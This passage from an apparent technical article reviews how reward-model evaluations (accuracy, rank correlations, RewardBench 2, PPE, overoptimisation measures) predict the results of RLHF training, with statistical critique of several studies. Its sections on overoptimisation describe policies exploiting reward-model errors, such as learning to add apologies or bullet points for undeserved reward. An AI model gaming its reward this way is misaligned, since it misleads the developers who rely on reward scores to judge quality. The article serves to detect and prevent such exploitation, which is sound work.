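| Measure on the 16,038 votes | What it compares | r with trained models' ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single votes | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Separability | How many pairs of the 20 models the scores clearly separate | 0.40 | −0.36 to 0.84 |
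| Row-wise Pearson | Win rates | 0.33 | −0.43 to 0.82 |
| Confidence agreement | Order of the clearly separated models | 0.12 | −0.59 to 0.73 |
| Kendall's τ | Ranking of the 20 models | 0.06 | −0.63 to 0.69 |
| Brier score (sign reversed) | Predicted probabilities | 0.06 | −0.63 to 0.70 |
| Spearman's ρ | Ranking of the 20 models | −0.05 | −0.69 to 0.63 |

The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B shows the difference between the first row and the last. It ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as people did (ρ = 0.95, the highest of the nine), but it had the lowest accuracy, 56.6%, and the Llama trained with it was among the weakest. Training relies on choices between single responses to the same prompt, so it makes sense that ranking whole systems well did little to help.

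Accuracy can also mislead. A baseline that always prefers the longer answer reached 59.8%, a higher accuracy than three of the nine reward models. Its row-wise Pearson correlation was only 0.32, while all nine reward models had at least 0.59.

### Why nine reward models cannot rank the measures

Frick and colleagues conclude that detailed measures such as accuracy are the best predictors, but only accuracy has an interval that excludes zero, and its lower end is close to zero. They report a higher correlation, 0.80, when they judge each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt. With nine reward models, the interval for this correlation is 0.29 to 0.96. They also found it by trying several ways of combining the categories, which makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance.

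All seven measures describe the same nine reward models, so the Williams test applies to the gaps between the measures. Accuracy's lead over row-wise Pearson gives t = 1.88 with six degrees of freedom (p = 0.11), and its lead over Spearman gives t = 2.09 (p = 0.08). Its leads over the other four measures have p-values between 0.08 and 0.14. None of these p-values is corrected for making six comparisons. If the gap of 0.38 between accuracy and row-wise Pearson is real, detecting it with 80% power would take about 19 reward models.

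The result also depends heavily on two related reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which had the highest accuracies and produced the two best language models. Without them, accuracy's correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.28 and that of row-wise Pearson from 0.33 to −0.42. Accuracy's is still higher, but the seven remaining reward models are too few to conclude much from either figure. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can rank systems well and still produce a poor language model when used for training, but it doesn't establish how the measures rank as predictors of training results.

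### RewardBench 2 for selection and for training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested many more reward models in *RewardBench 2*, but they measured outcomes by benchmark scores instead of human votes. In most of their own benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. They compared reward models' scores on it with the results of using those models in two ways.

The first was best-of-N selection. The language model Tülu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks. The confidence interval is 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models are independent. It should be somewhat wider, because many of them are variants Malik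 and colleagues trained from the same few base models. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which raises r.

The second use was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the policy keeps writing new responses and learns from the reward model's scores. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to similar performance, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

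Some high-scoring reward models even failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues had built them from a different base model than the policy's or trained them on different prompts. They say benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model and data instead of downloading the finished model.

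The flat stretch may partly reflect their choice to report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. If a weaker reward model improved the policy at first and damaged it later, the reported result would show the improvement but not the damage.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human votes by simulating them. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the "golden" model, whose scores stood in for true human preferences, while the other nine served as imperfect reward models. This gave 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that training achieved,

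[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)],

where J is the average golden score, π₀ the policy before optimisation, π the policy optimised with the imperfect reward model, and π* the policy optimised with the golden model itself.

Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The uncertainty is hard to calculate because the 90 combinations come from only ten reward models. For PPO, the confidence interval for the correlation is 0.50 to 0.75 if all 90 combinations are treated as independent and 0.02 to 0.90 if only the ten reward models are, and the correct interval lies between these two.

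In the same study, Pearson's r between imperfect and golden scores, with five responses per prompt, predicted the PPO results about as well as accuracy did (Spearman correlations of 0.685 and 0.671, each with a spread of about 0.02). The weaker result for row-wise Pearson in PPE may therefore be due more to averaging votes into win rates than to the coefficient itself.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (*R-Align*, 2026) found a more extreme case with two LLM judges used as reward models. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human preferences. They then trained the same policy with each judge, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

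Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' written reasons with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer but gives the answer's bullet points as the reason. A benchmark counts that verdict as correct, but training on it teaches the policy to add bullet points.

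Across seven judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 (interval −0.53 to 0.88) with the trained policies' performance, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons had a correlation of 0.95 (0.68 to 0.99). Most of that difference comes from RRM-32B, whose accuracy was a poor guide to its policy's performance. Accuracy was a good guide for the other six judges, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the second measure.

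### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A correlation can predict the benefit of best-of-N selection exactly if the reward model's errors are well behaved. Suppose that rewards and true quality for responses to one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The response with the highest reward among N is then better than the prompt's average by

r × m_N standard deviations of quality,

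where m_N is the average largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. For N = 16, m_N is 1.77, so a reward model with r = 0.80 gains 1.41 standard deviations and one with r = 0.70 gains 1.24. The relevant r is the within-prompt one, which in Landesberg's data was much lower than the overall correlation.

In practice, more optimisation often does harm, which this assumption rules out. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the reward model's scores usually keep rising, but true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It happens when the reward model scores certain responses too highly and optimisation makes those responses more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses that contained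 apologies.

A made-up example shows how little a correlation reveals about such an error. One response in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a reward of 5, far above the normal range, from the reward model with r = 0.80, although the response's true quality is −2. For the other responses, both scales have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over all responses, r falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, and a test set of 500 responses has a 61% chance of not containing the trick. The next table shows what happens when the developer picks the response with the highest reward.

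| Responses to choose from | Average reward of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −0.3 |

The trick hardly matters with 16 responses, but with 1,000, at least one response contains it in 63% of cases, and that response wins. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without such large samples, because each time the policy uses the trick, training makes it more likely to do so again.

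Wen and colleagues observed both patterns in their simulations. With one golden model, true scores hardly fell however strongly the researchers optimised, but with another, the scores dropped for nearly all the imperfect reward models, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

However, some reward errors do little harm, and some help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which responses become more likely during training. In its simplified model, training on a response raises that response's probability if its reward is above the policy's current average, and raises it more if the policy already produces the response often. A bad response with too high a reward therefore does little harm if that reward is still below average. An error on a very rare response also makes almost no difference within a given training time, but the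 longer the training, the rarer the response must be. Giving mediocre responses too low a reward can help a policy that often produces them and seldom produces excellent ones, by keeping it from getting stuck on the mediocre ones for a long time.

The effect of an error depends on the policy, so one accuracy figure cannot be right for all policies. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to represent true quality. They also tried a modified accuracy that doesn't count a mistake if the worse response scores below the policy's average reward. It usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but all the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so these results don't rule out a fairly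 strong relationship for any one language model.

### Overoptimisation and the design of the test

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for fixed tests that reveal this weakness in advance. They worked with mathematics problems, where true quality is simply whether the answer is correct. Their measure of overoptimisation is

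γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx.

Here x measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and k is the largest x tested. The curves f and g show how true quality and the reward model's score, respectively, change with x. γ is 0 if the curves coincide and grows as they separate.

For 14 reward models, γ was closely related to the results of both best-of-N selection and PPO (r² above 0.7 for PPO). But measuring γ took over 500,000 runs of each reward model, so Kim and colleagues compared how well 16 test designs that needed less computation predicted it.

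| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a human | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.01–0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.60–0.82 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.84–0.94 |

The mathematics section of the original RewardBench uses the first design. Its human solutions were short and its GPT-4 solutions long, so a reward model could tell them apart by length without checking the mathematics. In the last design, a reward model gets credit only if it scores all three correct solutions above all three incorrect ones. The difference between these two designs is too large to be chance, even with only 14 reward models. For one of the policies, r² was 0.94 for the last design, which is a correlation of 0.97 (interval 0.91 to 0.99). The first design's correlation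 was about 0.18 and is unlikely to be above 0.65.

Smaller differences are less certain. Kim and colleagues warn against choosing the test that best predicts γ, because one test had an r² near 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. The two PPO values correspond to correlations of 0.86 and 0.91, and their confidence intervals overlap widely, so the comparison is weak evidence for the warning, though the warning is reasonable on general grounds.

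### Fixed test sets and the policy's own responses

A fixed test set is still worth using first. Once people have labelled it, testing another reward model takes almost no extra work, and a low score is a good reason to drop a candidate. The test is most informative for best-of-N selection with a moderate N, where the reward model only has to choose among ordinary responses from an unchanged model. The test prompts should also resemble those in use. As Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with reworded or new ones, accuracy predicted PPO results steadily less well.

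Testing reward models on the policy's own responses has given mixed results. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of four different models, one of which was the policy before training. For PPO, the policy's own responses predicted best of the four (a Spearman correlation of 0.65, against 0.61 for the original mixed responses). For best-of-N, they predicted worst (0.64 against 0.75). This may be because a policy's responses before training don't yet contain the tricks it will learn. For PPO, the most useful test pairs contrasted very good responses with average ones, which is closer to what a policy produces late in training.

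The most relevant test therefore uses responses that the policy produces during or after training. People rate a sample of them, and the developer compares the ratings with the rewards. The correlation will usually be lower than on the fixed test set, because responses from a single policy vary less in quality (range restriction).

A correlation alone is also not enough at this stage. If the policy has learned to apologise in every response, every response gets the same undeserved bonus from the reward model, which leaves r unchanged. Comparing the average reward with the average human rating does show the problem. If the average reward rises from 0 to 2 between two checkpoints while the average human rating falls from 3.4 to 3.1, the policy is exploiting the reward model, even if r is the same at both.

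This check needs fewer labels than a comparison of two close correlations. With 200 rated responses from each checkpoint and a standard deviation of 1 in the human ratings, the difference between the average ratings has a standard error of 0.1, so the drop of 0.3 would be significant. A developer can use the fixed test set to choose two or three reward models, start a short training run with each, and use the remaining labels for the responses those runs produce.
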